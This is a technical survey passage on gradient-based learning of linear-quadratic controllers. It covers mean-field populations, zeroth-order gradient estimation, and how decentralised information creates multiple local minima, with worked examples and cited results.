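### Estimating the gradient from costs

A learner that does not know the model can estimate the gradient from simulated costs alone, which is called zeroth-order estimation. It adds a random matrix U of fixed size r to the gain, runs the system with the gain K + U, and records the total cost. After M such runs, the estimate is

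∇C(K) ≈ (D / r²) × average of [ cost of K + U ] × U

where D is the number of entries in K. Perturbations that raise the cost get more weight than those that lower it, so the average points uphill.

In one dimension U is either r or −r, and the expected estimate is (C(k + r) − C(k − r)) / (2r). For the one-gain regulator at k = 1 with r = 0.1, this is 2.02, while the true gradient is 2. A smaller r reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier. Even if the runs returned the exact expected cost, each would contribute either 22.3 or −18.3 to the average, so the average of 1,000 runs would have a standard error of about 0.6. With r = 0.01 the bias almost disappears, but reaching the same standard error takes 100 times as many runs.

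For a population, the learner perturbs K and L at the same time with independent matrices U and V, and every agent uses the same perturbed gains. The simulator returns one cost, which the learner multiplies by U to estimate the gradient for K and by V to estimate the gradient for L. Because U and V are independent, the effect of each perturbation averages out of the other estimate, so the learner doesn't need to observe C_dev and C_avg separately.

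The method requires a simulator that can restart the population as often as necessary. Each run must also stop after some number of steps T, which leaves out later costs. With a discount factor of 0.9 and T = 40, the omitted steps account for about 1.5% of the total weight.

### What the theorems guarantee

Carmona and colleagues prove linear convergence in three settings. In the first, the learner knows the model and computes exact gradients. In the second, it estimates the gradients with an idealised simulator that uses the exact mean of an infinite population. In the third, it has only a simulator of N identical agents and uses their average state. In all three, the number of updates needed for an accuracy of ε grows like log(1/ε) if the step size is small enough and, where these parameters apply, r is small and M, T and N are large.

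The guarantees for estimated gradients hold only with high probability. In the 2019 version, the probability of failure after k updates is at most k(ε/d)^d for d-dimensional states. For d = 1, k = 800 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.8, so success is guaranteed only with probability at least 0.2. In their 2026 monograph, Carmona and Laurière let the user choose the probability of failure, and the required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of that probability's inverse.

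They also show that the cost with N agents differs from the mean-field cost by order 1/N, so their theorem requires the number of agents to grow at least as fast as 1/ε.

The theorems cover only gains for which the norm of A − BK is below 1/√γ (1.05 at γ = 0.9), with a similar condition on L. This is stronger than requiring stability, because the norm can be large even when the spectral radius is small. The earlier example of a gain with a single 4 in one corner gives a norm of 4, so the theorems leave out some stabilising gains. The cost need not go to infinity at the edge of this smaller set, so lowering the cost does not guarantee that the learner stays inside. Carmona and Laurière therefore also assume that all gains in the sublevel set stay a minimum distance from the edge.

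Frikha, Pham and Song (2024), in *Full error analysis of policy gradient learning algorithms*, do not need this assumption. They study the same kind of population in continuous time and allow every gain that keeps the discounted cost finite. They prove that each sublevel set is bounded and that the gradient is smooth on it, so a constant step size is enough. Their agents also receive an entropy bonus, but for the policies they consider it adds only a constant to the cost and does not change which gains are best. The cost again splits into a part for deviations and a part for the average, and the dominance constants have the same form as in discrete time.

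In this model, the population average starts from a fixed value, so only common noise can make it vary. With d-dimensional states, gradient dominance for the average requires at least d − 1 independent sources of common noise.

When the model is unknown, Frikha and colleagues account for five sources of error: the size of the perturbations, the finite horizon, the time grid, the finite population and the limited number of samples. Linear convergence holds with high probability if all five errors are small enough.

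They tested the algorithm on a one-dimensional example with 100 agents, and the error in the cost almost vanished after about 200 updates. This test is easy because the discount rate is so high that a cost one time unit later counts for about two billionths of its value, and the optimal gains are close to zero, so the agents only have to learn to do almost nothing. The step size also increased during the run, whereas the theorem covers a constant step size.

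### Tests with 2 to 100 agents

Carmona and Laurière's experiments are more demanding. In the first, states and actions are single numbers and the discount factor is 0.9. The average follows x̄′ = x̄ + ū plus noise, as in the one-gain example, and the optimal gains are about 0.21 for deviations and 0.59 for the average. The learner starts from K = 0 and L = 0.1 and makes 800 updates, each based on 1,000 simulated runs of 40 steps. In a second experiment, states and actions are two-dimensional, so the learner has to find eight numbers. Each update there uses 24,000 runs.

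The table shows how far the learned policy's cost was above the mean-field optimum, averaged over the last 200 updates and 20 random seeds.

| Simulator | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.217% | 0.0781% |
| 100 agents | 0.0595% | 0.0324% |
| Idealised, infinite population | 0.0623% | 0.0339% |

The small advantage of 100 agents over the idealised simulator is probably due to chance, since individual runs varied considerably. With 10 agents, the error in the two-dimensional experiment was already 0.0370%. The errors in the two columns are not comparable, because the second experiment used far more runs per update and larger perturbations.

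Two agents do worse even though the optimal gains are the same for every population size from two upwards. In the one-dimensional experiment, the cost with N agents is

(1 − 1/N) C_dev(K) + (1 + 1/N) C_avg(L)

With N = 2, the weights are 1/2 and 3/2. The gradient for K is therefore half as large as in an infinite population, and K improves more slowly, while L improves faster at first. Measured by the cost of the two-agent team, the error is 0.126% instead of 0.217%. For 100 agents, the two measures are almost equal.

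In these tests, small populations were enough to learn nearly optimal gains, but the learner needed many simulation runs. The first experiment used 800,000 to find two numbers, and the second used 19.2 million to find eight. If the model is known, solving two Riccati equations gives the same gains almost immediately.

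## How distributed information breaks gradient dominance

Gradient dominance can fail when agents observe less than their own state and the population average. The argument has four steps:

1. A limit on information fixes some entries of the gain at zero.
2. The stabilising gains that satisfy this limit can form several separate pieces.
3. If the cost goes to infinity at the edge of each piece and for very large gains, every piece contains a minimum, where the gradient is zero.
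4. Gradient dominance would make each of these minima globally optimal. If two of them have different costs, the cost is therefore not gradient dominated.

*Connectivity Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Static Decentralized Controllers* (Feng and Lavaei, 2020) shows how the pieces arise. It also proves that the cost rises to infinity as step 3 requires if the cost weights are positive definite, the starting state varies in every direction and no observation is redundant.

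### Two controllers that must reverse together

Feng and Lavaei work in continuous time, where the state changes at the rate ẋ = Ax + Bu, and they write the policy as u = Kx, without a minus sign. The system is stable if every eigenvalue of A + BK has a negative real part. For a two-by-two matrix, this means a negative trace and a positive determinant.

One of their examples has two states and two controllers. With simple values for its parameters, it becomes

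ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₂

ẋ₂ = u₁

The controllers use u₁ = k₁₁x₁ + k₁₂x₂ and u₂ = k₂₁x₁ + k₂₂x₂, and the system is stable if

k₁₂ + k₂₁ < 0 and k₁₂k₂₁ − (1 + k₂₂)k₁₁ > 0

Now suppose that the second controller cannot observe x₁, so that k₂₁ = 0. The conditions become k₁₂ < 0 and (1 + k₂₂)k₁₁ < 0. There are two ways to make this product negative:

- k₁₁ < 0 and k₂₂ > −1
- k₁₁ > 0 and k₂₂ < −1

Any continuous path between these two pieces must cross k₁₁ = 0 or k₂₂ = −1, and the system is unstable at either value. At k₁₁ = 0, neither controller reacts to x₁. At k₂₂ = −1, the second controller cancels the only influence on x₁, so x₁ never returns to zero. If the second controller reverses the effect of x₂ on x₁, the first must also reverse its reaction to x₁ to keep the system stable.

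The two pieces are connected if the second controller can observe x₁. For example, one path between them starts at k₁₁ = k₁₂ = −1 and k₂₁ = k₂₂ = 0. First, k₂₁ falls to −1, so that the second controller pulls x₁ back by itself. Then k₁₁ rises from −1 to 1 while k₂₂ falls from 0 to −2, and finally k₂₁ returns to 0. Every gain along this path is stabilising.

To compare the minima, let the cost be the integral of x₁² + x₂² + u₁² + u₂² over time, and let the two starting states be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner's gradient is then zero at exactly one gain in each piece.

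| Case | k₁₁ | k₁₂ | k₂₁ | k₂₂ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both controllers observe everything | −0.41 | −1.29 | −0.91 | −0.41 | 2.20 |
| k₂₁ = 0, piece with k₁₁ < 0 | −1.00 | −1.89 | 0 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| k₂₁ = 0, piece with k₁₁ > 0 | 1.00 | −2.84 | 0 | −2.17 | 5.26 |

The missing observation raises the lowest achievable cost from 2.20 to 3.40. A learner that starts with k₁₁ > 0 and takes small steps ends at 5.26, 55% above this minimum. The gradient there is zero but the excess cost is 1.86, so no constant κ satisfies the dominance inequality.

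Feng and Lavaei found the same behaviour in a simulation of a similar system, in which each controller observes one state. Gradient descent stopped at a minimum with a cost of 18.08, while the minimum in the other piece had a cost of 12.88.

### How many pieces there can be

Even a controller with a single adjustable number can have two separate stabilising ranges. In one of Feng and Lavaei's examples, the controller observes one combination of three states and multiplies it by k. The system is stable if k is between about −7.0 and −5.9, or below about −14.2, but not in between. They prove that a system with n states and one adjustable number has at most n/2 stabilising ranges, rounded up.

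With many gains, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Feng and Lavaei's first family of examples is a chain of n states in which only the first state dies out by itself. Disturbances elsewhere have to travel along the chain to reach it. One adjustable number kᵢ affects the link between states i − 1 and i in both directions, and the chain is stable only if

(fᵢ + kᵢ)(hᵢ + kᵢ) > 0 for every link i = 2, …, n

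where fᵢ and hᵢ are fixed numbers that describe the link without control. If fᵢ = −1 and hᵢ = 2, for instance, kᵢ must be either below −2 or above 1. Each of the n − 1 links offers two such ranges, so there are at least 2^(n−1) pieces. For 50 states, that is about 5.6 × 10^14.

Their other family is closer to a team of agents, because each controller observes one state and has one gain of its own. The condition for each link now involves the gains of two neighbouring controllers:

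(hᵢ + kᵢ₋₁)(fᵢ + kᵢ) > 0 for every i = 2, …, n

Some combinations of signs are contradictory, so there are fewer pieces. For suitable values of fᵢ and hᵢ, their number is at least the nth term of the Fibonacci sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …. For 50 states, this is about 20 billion.

In *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping*, Feng and Lavaei (2019) tested a four-state chain of this kind, for which the theory predicts at least five pieces. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 randomly sampled gains and found five different solutions.

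The exponential growth also occurs with random parameters. Feng and Lavaei prove that if fᵢ and hᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected number of pieces is at least (3/2)^(n−2), or about 280 million for 50 states. Exponential growth can also occur when there are more ties between the agents. As long as each agent interacts with the ones before and after it, some choice of parameters gives exponentially many pieces, even among gains of limited size.

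A smooth change of variables cannot make these problems convex, because a convex set is connected and such a change cannot join the separate pieces of the set of feasible gains. This rules out the kind of convex reformulation that explains gradient dominance for a single controller.

Another approach lets the learner use the forbidden entries at first but penalizes their use. Ding, Feng and Lavaei (2019) show in *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* that a sufficiently large penalty brings back exponentially many minima. They also tested a method that raises the penalty in stages on a system with three states. The method reached a solution with a cost of 332.5 from 698 of 700 random starts when the initial penalty weight was 10, but from only 169 when it was 50. The other 531 ended at a cost of 454.3.

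### How often descent gets stuck

Feng and Lavaei conclude in an earlier conference paper, *On the Exponential Number of Connected Components for the Feasible Set*, that local search fails for the general decentralised problem. This is true in the worst case, but many systems are easier. When they generated 100 systems with three states and random matrices A and B, they could not find a second family of local solutions in 92 of them. However, three states are too few to reveal exponential growth, and a search from random starts can miss solutions.

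The pieces trap a learner only if its steps are small. A large step can jump over the unstable gains between two pieces without the algorithm detecting them. In another three-state test by Ding and colleagues, narrow gaps separated the optimal piece and two worse ones. In 10,000 random trials, Newton's method jumped from one of the worse pieces to the optimal one 586 times, compared with 6,674 times when it tried larger steps first. It never jumped from the other worse piece to the optimal one with either setting.

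Jumps can also move the search away from the optimum. In a version of this system without gaps between the pieces, some runs of Newton's method started in the optimal piece and ended at a worse minimum.

All these results concern static linear policies, which use only the current observation and can be far from optimal, as in Witsenhausen's counterexample. The number of pieces therefore measures how hard it is to search for a static linear policy. Searching for a non-linear policy or one with memory may avoid this problem or raise different ones.

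### Bad minima without separate pieces

Under an information limit, the learner follows the projected gradient, which is the full gradient with the forbidden entries set to zero. In the two-controller example, at the minimum with cost 5.26, the full gradient's entry for k₂₁ is about 5.0 and the other three are zero. Lowering k₂₁ would reduce the cost, but the second controller cannot observe x₁, so the learner has to ignore this entry and the projected gradient is zero.

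This can happen even if the forbidden information has no value. In one example, Ding and colleagues chose the cost so that the best gain for a controller that observes everything is diagonal and has a cost of zero. Separate controllers that each observe one state can use the same gain, so they have all the information they need. From some starts, however, the search over such controllers ended at local minima with costs of 7,357.5 and 16,237. Restricting the search created these minima.

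The projected gradient can also vanish at a bad gain when all stabilising gains form a single piece. Suppose that both states in the two-controller example also decay slowly by themselves:

ẋ₁ = −0.05x₁ + x₂ + u₂

ẋ₂ = −0.05x₂ + u₁

The two pieces with k₂₁ = 0 are now connected, because x₁ decays to zero even if neither controller acts on it. But a path between them still has to pass through k₂₂ = −1, where x₁ decays at a rate of only 0.05, so the cost of x₁ alone is the integral of e^(−0.1t), which is 10.

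The slow decay lowers the cost of every gain that was already stabilising, so the bad gain from the table now has a cost below 5.26. A learner that starts there and takes small descent steps cannot reach a cost of 10, so it stays on the side with k₂₂ < −1. That side must contain a minimum.

This minimum is not the global one. For any gain on that side, reversing the signs of k₁₁ and 1 + k₂₂ produces a gain on the other side. The states have the same average squares under both gains, but the new gain has a lower cost because the second controller's actions are smaller. Connecting the pieces is therefore not enough to restore gradient dominance.

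### Memory and saddle points

The standard model of control with noisy observations and memory is linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, in which a single controller observes y = Cx + v, where v is noise. Its memory is a vector ξ, and it acts according to

ξ̇ = A_K ξ + B_K y

u = C_K ξ

The learner adjusts the three matrices A_K, B_K and C_K.

*Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Tang and Li, 2022) proves that the stabilising controllers form at most two separate pieces when the controller has as many memory variables as the system has states. If there are two, reversing the sign of one memory variable turns a controller in one piece into an equally good controller in the other, so it does not matter which piece the learner starts in.

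But the gradient can also be zero at suboptimal controllers. Consider the one-dimensional system ẋ = −x + u + w with the observation y = x + v, where w and v are noise of unit intensity and the cost rate is x² + u². The controller with A_K = −1 and B_K = C_K = 0 always outputs u = 0. The gradient is zero at this controller, but its average cost is 0.5, compared with about 0.485 for the best controller.

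The gradient is zero at the do-nothing controller, so it gives the learner no direction for improvement. Changing B_K alone has no effect because the controller does not use its memory, and changing C_K alone has no effect because the memory is empty. If both change slightly, to b and c, the cost becomes approximately 0.5 + bc/4. The cost falls if b and c have opposite signs and rises if they have the same sign, so the do-nothing controller is a saddle point.

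Zheng and colleagues prove that at every suboptimal point with zero gradient, some part of the memory either receives nothing from the observations or has no influence on the action. So if descent reaches a point with zero gradient where the whole memory is in use, that point is a global optimum.

Saddle points are less harmful than bad minima because errors in the estimated gradient usually push the learner away from them. Escape can still be slow, especially where the second derivatives are also zero. Zheng and colleagues show that such saddle points can occur.

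Step 3 of the argument can fail here as well. In the one-dimensional example, the controller with A_K = 0, B_K = −ε and C_K = ε approaches the edge of the stabilising set as ε shrinks to zero, but its cost approaches 0.5 instead of infinity. A rising cost therefore no longer reliably keeps the learner away from the edge.

Zheng and colleagues consider a single controller that receives all the observations. Feng and Lavaei expect memory to connect the pieces better for decentralised controllers too, but leave the question to future work.

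### A population in which agents observe only their own state

In the cooperative population with mean-field sharing, all agents use the policy uᵢ = −K(xᵢ − x̄) − Lx̄. An agent that observes only its own state, and uses a static linear policy, has to use uᵢ = −Kxᵢ. This is the same policy with L = K, so one gain now controls both the deviations and the average:

C(K) = C_dev(K) + C_avg(K)

Each part is still gradient dominated by itself. With two separate gains, a zero gradient meant that both parts were at their minimum. With one gain, it means only that the two parts' gradients cancel, so the proof of gradient dominance no longer works.

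In the earlier example, xᵢ′ = 0.5xᵢ + 0.9x̄ + uᵢ + wᵢ, suppose common noise gives the average a noise variance of 1, the same as the deviations. With separate gains of 0.27 for the deviations and 0.99 for the average, the total cost is 3.51. A single gain must lie between 0.4 and 1.5 to stabilise both systems. The best single gain is about 0.78, where the slopes of the two parts of the cost, about 2.75 and −2.75, cancel. The total cost there is 4.36, so not observing the average raises the cost by 24%.

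Gradient descent still finds the best single gain in this example. If states and actions are scalars, C_dev and C_avg are both convex in K, so their sum is too. The gradient dominance proof no longer applies under the constraint L = K, but the constraint alone does not create a suboptimal local minimum.

With two-dimensional states, however, the constraint can split the stabilising set. Consider a population in continuous time with

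ẋᵢ = Dx̄ + uᵢ − 2ū + noise

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −3. An agent's own action moves it directly, but the average action pushes everyone in the opposite direction, twice as strongly. If all agents use uᵢ = Kxᵢ, the matrix K governs the deviations and the matrix D − K governs the average. Both systems can be stable only if k₁₂ and k₂₁ have opposite signs.

For example, the gain with k₁₁ = 0, k₁₂ = 2, k₂₁ = −2 and k₂₂ = −1 stabilises both systems, and so does the gain with k₁₂ = −2 and k₂₁ = 2. No path of stabilising gains connects them, because k₁₂ and k₂₁ would have to pass through zero. If the agents could also observe the average, they could use separate gains, and the stabilising pairs of gains would form a single piece.

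Gradient descent can then miss the optimum. Suppose the cost is the average squared difference between each agent's action and K\*xᵢ, where K\* is a stabilising gain with k₁₂ > 0. K\* is optimal, with zero cost, but a learner that starts with k₁₂ < 0 cannot reach it in small steps.

The number of pieces in such a population does not grow with the number of agents, because the common gain only has to stabilise one system for the deviations and one for the average. The exponential counts come from chains in which every controller has its own gain. If the population has many types, each with its own gain, and their averages influence each other in a chain, the number of pieces can again grow exponentially, this time with the number of types.

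A large population can also make the edge of the stabilising set hard to detect. Without common noise, the average of N agents in the one-dimensional example has a noise variance of 1/N, so C_avg has a weight of about 1/N in the total cost. A gain of 0.27 suits the deviations but cannot stabilise the average, so the best common gain for large N is just above 0.4.

With 10,000 agents and K = 0.41, the average contributes only about 0.006 to a total cost of 1.18, even though any disturbance to it shrinks by just 1% per step. At K = 0.39 the average is unstable, but short simulation runs would look almost the same, so a learner that estimates costs from them could move K into the unstable range without detecting the change.

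### What descent can still achieve

Hu and colleagues regard direct policy search as the main practical option for distributed control, where convex reformulations are often unavailable. Its guarantees are weaker there than with full information. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Control*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2019) study agents that each observe part of the state and adjust their own gains using estimates of the team's average cost. They prove that descent with estimated gradients reaches gains at which the gradient is small.

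With probability at least 0.7, the gains are stabilising after every update and their squared gradients average at most ε. Repeating the learning process can raise this probability. The number of samples grows like n³/ε⁴ times a factor that depends on the system's size and how fast information spreads between the agents, where n is the total number of adjustable entries in the agents' gains.

Without gradient dominance, a small gradient does not imply a small excess cost, as the minimum at 5.26 shows. Li and colleagues also note that their algorithm explores only the piece that contains the starting gain, so the result depends heavily on where it starts.

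Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated building with four zones, each with a sensor and an adjustable air supply. After 250 updates, the controllers kept the temperatures close to the target of 22 °C while it was 30 °C outside. They did not compare the result with the best decentralised controller, so the test does not show whether descent stopped at a worse minimum.

Descent can also improve a policy that is already reasonably good. Nguyen and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Policy Improvement From Private Information For Decentralized LQG Teams*, study teams whose members learn each other's observations and actions only after a delay of two or more steps. They start from a linear baseline policy, keep its gain on the shared information fixed, and adjust only the gains on private information, which is the difference between a member's recent observations and the values predicted from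 the shared information.

For a known model, Nguyen and Malikopoulos derive the exact gradient with respect to these private gains. They show that each gradient step amounts to a regression that predicts from a member's private information how its action should change, given both immediate and later costs.

In an example with two members, each observing one of two states, and a five-step delay, the method reduced the cost by 28% compared with the baseline. The best linear policy for such problems is intractable to compute, so it is unclear how much further the cost could fall. The method also cannot find improvements that require several members to change their policies together. It could therefore stop at a point like the do-nothing controller, where changing B_K or C_K alone has no effect.

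## Conditions under which global convergence returns

Gradient descent under distributed information can stop at a poor gain, but not in every problem. Some problems have structure that rules out bad stationary points, which are suboptimal gains where the learner's gradient is zero. In others, the agents can get close to the optimum even though such points exist.

### Convex problems in disguise

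Many of the positive results have the same explanation. Suppose that a smooth change of variables q = g(K) turns the cost into a convex function F, so that C(K) = F(g(K)). By the chain rule,

∇C(K) = Dg(K)ᵀ ∇F(g(K))

where Dg(K) is the matrix of derivatives of g. If this matrix is invertible, ∇C(K) can be zero only where ∇F is zero, and a convex function is at its minimum wherever its gradient is zero. Every stationary point of C is then globally optimal, even if C itself is not convex.

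The argument fails where Dg(K) is not invertible. For example, if F(q) = (q − 1)² and q = k², the cost (k² − 1)² has a stationary point at k = 0, where it equals 1 rather than its minimum of 0, because the derivative of k² vanishes there. The do-nothing controller from the previous section is a saddle point for the same reason. The cost near it depends on the product bc, and both partial derivatives of bc are zero at b = c = 0.

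If F is gradient dominated with constant κ, and multiplying any vector by Dg(K)ᵀ leaves it with at least s > 0 times its original length, then C is also gradient dominated, with constant κ/s². Hu and colleagues use maps from policies to convex problems to explain results that earlier papers proved separately for each problem.

When the agents' information is limited, the gains they may use must also correspond to a convex set of values of q, such as a line or a plane. Otherwise, minimising F over that set is not a convex problem.

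### Quadratic invariance

A problem with two steps shows when this requirement holds. Let x₁ = x₀ + u₀ + w₀ and x₂ = x₁ + u₁ + w₁, with the policy u₀ = ax₀ and u₁ = bx₀ + cx₁. The second action responds to x₁, which already contains the first action, so

u₁ = (b + ac)x₀ + c(x₀ + w₀)

The product ac makes a quadratic cost nonconvex in a, b and c. But if we replace b by q = b + ac, all states and actions are linear in a, q and c, and the cost becomes convex. We can always recover b as q − ac.

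Now suppose the agent forgets x₀, so b = 0. The allowed values of q then satisfy q = ac, which is a curved surface, and the argument no longer applies.

Quadratic invariance is the general form of this condition. Let K be the matrix that turns all observations over time into actions, and let G describe how actions affect later observations. The information limit is quadratically invariant if, for every allowed K, the product KGK is also allowed. In the example, KGK has the entry ac in b's position, so b must be free.

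When each agent sees only some of the observations, the condition means that if agent i uses an observation that agent j's action can affect, agent i must also be allowed to use whatever agent j based that action on. This is close to the partially nested structure described earlier.

In *First Order Methods For Globally Optimal Distributed Controllers Beyond Quadratic Invariance*, Furieri and Kamgarpour (2019) prove that under such patterns every stationary point is a global optimum, and that gradient descent with suitable step sizes converges to the optimal cost. They consider linear policies with memory over a finite horizon, where the cost is finite for every gain, so there is no stabilising set that could be disconnected. They do not give a rate, but the sublevel sets are bounded, so the general argument above gives a dominance constant for each starting gain.

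For a learner without a model, descent on K has an advantage over solving the convex problem directly. The learner can estimate the gradient with respect to K from simulated costs, but it does not know G, which the change of variables depends on.

In a test with five unstable states and three time steps, the cost was not convex in the 30 free gains. Furieri and Kamgarpour started descent from many random gains between −10 and 10, and every run reached a cost of 796.5627 within 700 updates. A convex solver found the same minimum.

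However, this requires more memory. The number of gains grows with the square of the number of steps, so with a horizon of 100 steps the same example would have 25,250 gains instead of 30.

When agents influence each other through the population average, own-state information fails the test. Each agent's state depends on everyone's past actions, so the test would require each agent to have everyone's observations. Mean-field sharing passes if all agents use the same gains, because multiplying matrices that treat all agents alike gives another such matrix.

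Quadratic invariance is necessary for this convex reformulation, but gradient descent can succeed without it. Furieri and Kamgarpour call a problem uniquely stationary if all its stationary points are globally optimal. In one of their examples, two agents without memory each observe one state. This setup violates quadratic invariance, but the cost is still a convex polynomial in the two gains, and gradient descent found the optimum in 11 updates on average.

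Uniquely stationary problems are hard to recognise in advance. Checking the definition requires knowing the optimum, and checking whether a polynomial cost is convex is NP-hard in general, although a fast test works in some cases. In 2019, Furieri and Kamgarpour did not know whether any finite-horizon problem fails to be uniquely stationary. The separate pieces in the previous section suggest that some do, because the cost landscape of memoryless policies over a long enough horizon is almost the same as over an infinite one.

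### Games with a common average

*Reinforcement Learning in Nonzero-sum Linear Quadratic Deep Structured Games* (Roudneshin, Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2020) studies games that are closer to mean-field models. The players have the same linear dynamics as the cooperative population with mean-field sharing, and they affect each other only through the average state and action. Each player observes its own state and the average, but minimises its own cost. As in that population, all players use one gain, K, for deviations from the average and another, L, for the average.

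Only one player learns. It works out how its own cost would change if it alone changed the gains K and L, and takes a gradient descent step. The other players then copy the new gains. With n players, increasing the learner's action by 1 raises the average action by 1/n and the learner's deviation from that average by 1 − 1/n.

Roudneshin and colleagues state a dominance inequality for the learner's cost and conclude that descent converges to a Nash equilibrium from any stabilising start. They extend this conclusion to gradients estimated from simulated costs. The theorem covers any number of players, but it assumes that all players have equal weight in the average and that the equilibrium equations have a unique stable solution.

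The proof is less convincing than the one for teams. The inequality compares the learner's cost when everyone uses the same gains with its cost at the equilibrium, but the equilibrium generally does not minimise this common cost. Near such an equilibrium, the excess cost can grow in proportion to the distance from it, while the squared gradient grows only with the square of that distance, so the inequality cannot hold there. A low common cost also does not imply low exploitability, as the coin toss in the two-road example showed.

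One can confirm convergence directly in the simple case where states and actions are single numbers, the population is infinite, the relevant cost weights are positive, and players affect each other only through their costs. The update for K is here ordinary descent for a regulator. The update for L always points towards its equilibrium value as long as the average is not zero, so small enough steps reach the equilibrium.

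In other cases the main evidence comes from simulations. In one simulation with ten players and a model-free method, both gains reached their equilibrium values after 6,000 updates, which took about ten hours on an ordinary processor. Each update used 1,500 samples, for a total of nine million. In another simulation, the equilibrium gains approached a limit as the number of players rose from 2 to 100.

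### Damping

Damping makes every state decay faster on its own. In continuous time, it replaces A with A − αI, which has the same effect as multiplying the cost at time t by e^(−2αt). With α = 0.2, a cost at time 5 counts for 14% of its full value.

More damping never makes a stabilising gain unstable, and it lowers the cost of every such gain. Feng and Lavaei prove that enough damping also removes all bad local minima if each agent acts only on its own states and has as many actions as states, and if the cost of actions does not link different agents. When disturbances die out quickly without control, strong control adds more to the cost than it removes, so all local minima move towards the zero gain, K = 0. The cost also becomes convex on any bounded set of gains, which leaves only one minimum.

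For a four-state chain with five local minima, Feng and Lavaei raised α from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.002 and followed each minimum by restarting descent from the previous solution. The poor minima had all disappeared by about α = 0.2, and from there every search followed the same path. Following this path back to α = 0 gave a stabilising gain with a lower cost than the poor minima.

This suggests a practical method of solving the damped problem and then gradually reducing the damping. But the theorem covers only the damped problem, whose best solution may not lead to the best solution of the original. In some random three-state systems, the ranking of the local minima changed with α. In another, the search followed one path as the researchers lowered the damping and a different one as they raised it again.

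The method may not even return a stabilising gain. For example, if ẋ = 0.1x + u, setting u = 0 has a finite cost at α = 0.2 although the undamped state grows without limit. Damping can also be too weak to remove a bad minimum. In the two-controller example, the decay rate of 0.05, which is equivalent to damping with α = 0.05, joined the two pieces but left the bad minimum in place.

### Networks in which influence fades

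On some networks, agents lose little by ignoring those far away. *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems* (Shin, Lin and colleagues, 2022) starts from the optimal gain for a controller that observes everything, then sets to zero every entry that links agents more than κ steps apart on the network. If κ is large enough, the remaining gain stabilises the system, and its performance gap from the optimal controller shrinks exponentially as κ grows.

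This is because the optimal gain itself fades with distance. In a building, for instance, the temperature of a distant room affects how best to heat a given room only through the rooms in between, so an agent that ignores that temperature makes only a small error.

The theorem requires that the number of agents within κ steps of an agent grow more slowly than exponentially in κ. On a square grid, this number grows like κ², and an agent has 61 agents within five steps, including itself. In a mean-field population, by contrast, every agent directly influences every other, so one step reaches the whole population.

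Zhang, Li and Li (2022), in *On the Optimal Control of Network LQR with Spatially-Exponential Decaying Structure*, allow direct influence between all agents if it fades exponentially with distance. The optimal gain then also fades almost exponentially with distance, though slightly more slowly as the number of agents N grows. To get within ε of the optimal cost, agents need to observe others up to a distance of order ln(1/ε) times a power of ln N.

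Local dynamics are not enough for this result. In a counterexample with 100 agents, each state grows by 10% per step without control, and each action affects the agent's own state and that of one neighbour. The optimal gain has large entries even between distant agents, because an agent that corrects its own state disturbs its neighbour, who has to compensate and so disturbs the next one. If the states shrink by 10% per step, the entries of the optimal gain decay with distance. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the system can be stabilised by some gain whose entries decay with distance.

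These results show that a good limited-range policy exists. They don't show that gradient descent will find it from any starting point. The shortened gain is also a safe starting point for further descent, because small enough steps can only lower its cost. But computing it means first solving the problem for the whole network, which requires a model.

### Policies built from recent history

Gradient dominance can also return for a single controller with noisy observations if it uses a different kind of memory. In the standard solution, a Kalman filter combines past observations and actions into an estimate x̂ of the state, and the controller applies u = Kx̂. As the previous section showed, a learner that adjusts the filter and the gain K together can get stuck at a saddle point.

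*On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (Fallah, Toso and Anderson, 2025) replaces the adjustable memory with a list z of the last p actions and p observations. The Kalman estimate is approximately a linear function of this list, x̂ ≈ S_p z, where the matrix S_p depends on the system and the noise but not on the policy.

The policies for which dominance returns are those of the form u = KS_p z, where K would stabilise the system if the controller could observe the state. For these policies, the problem is equivalent to an ordinary regulator whose state is x̂, so the proof by Fazel and colleagues applies. Two further conditions are necessary:

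- The history is long enough for S_p to have full row rank, so that different gains K give different policies.
- The noise that enters the estimate, together with the dynamics, makes x̂ vary in every direction.

The dominance inequality holds for the cost with an infinite history. With a finite history, the cost and its gradient differ from their infinite-history values by amounts that shrink exponentially as the history length p grows. A longer history therefore reduces this error, but running the algorithm for longer does not remove it.

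The restriction to gains of the form KS_p is essential. In a system with four states, two actions and two observations, a history of ten steps has 40 entries, so an unrestricted gain has 80 parameters. The gains covered by the theorem have only eight degrees of freedom. A model-free learner must still be given the allowed directions in the larger space, and Fallah and colleagues assume that it is.

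They tested the method on an unstable system of this size. To find a stabilising policy to start from, they first discounted future costs so heavily that doing nothing had a finite cost, then raised the discount factor to 1 in stages. This procedure worked in the test, though it has no guarantee here. The main algorithm then came close to the optimum. The remaining gap came from the finite history and errors in the estimated gradients.

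The theorem does not cover a team whose members remember only their own observations, because S_p generally combines all of them.

### Agents that see other agents' actions

Instead of restricting the policies, Liu, Jing and Wang (2026), in *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation*, give agents more to work with. The agents act in a fixed order within each time step, and an agent may see some of the actions that others have just chosen. With the matrix K for observed states and M for observed actions, the policy is

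u = −Kx + Mu, which is the same as u = −(I − M)⁻¹Kx

Even if K and M contain many zeros, the combined gain (I − M)⁻¹K can have none. For example, if agent 1 uses u₁ = −k₁x₁ and agent 2 uses u₂ = −k₂x₂ + ℓu₁, then agent 2 responds to x₁ with a gain of ℓk₁, although it never observes x₁.

Liu and colleagues determine when such policies can represent almost every possible gain, and therefore usually the centralised optimum. Each agent must observe at least as many variables, counting both states and actions, as there are state variables in the whole system. Observing actions therefore doesn't reduce the total amount of information an agent needs. The first agent to act sees no actions, so it must observe every state variable.

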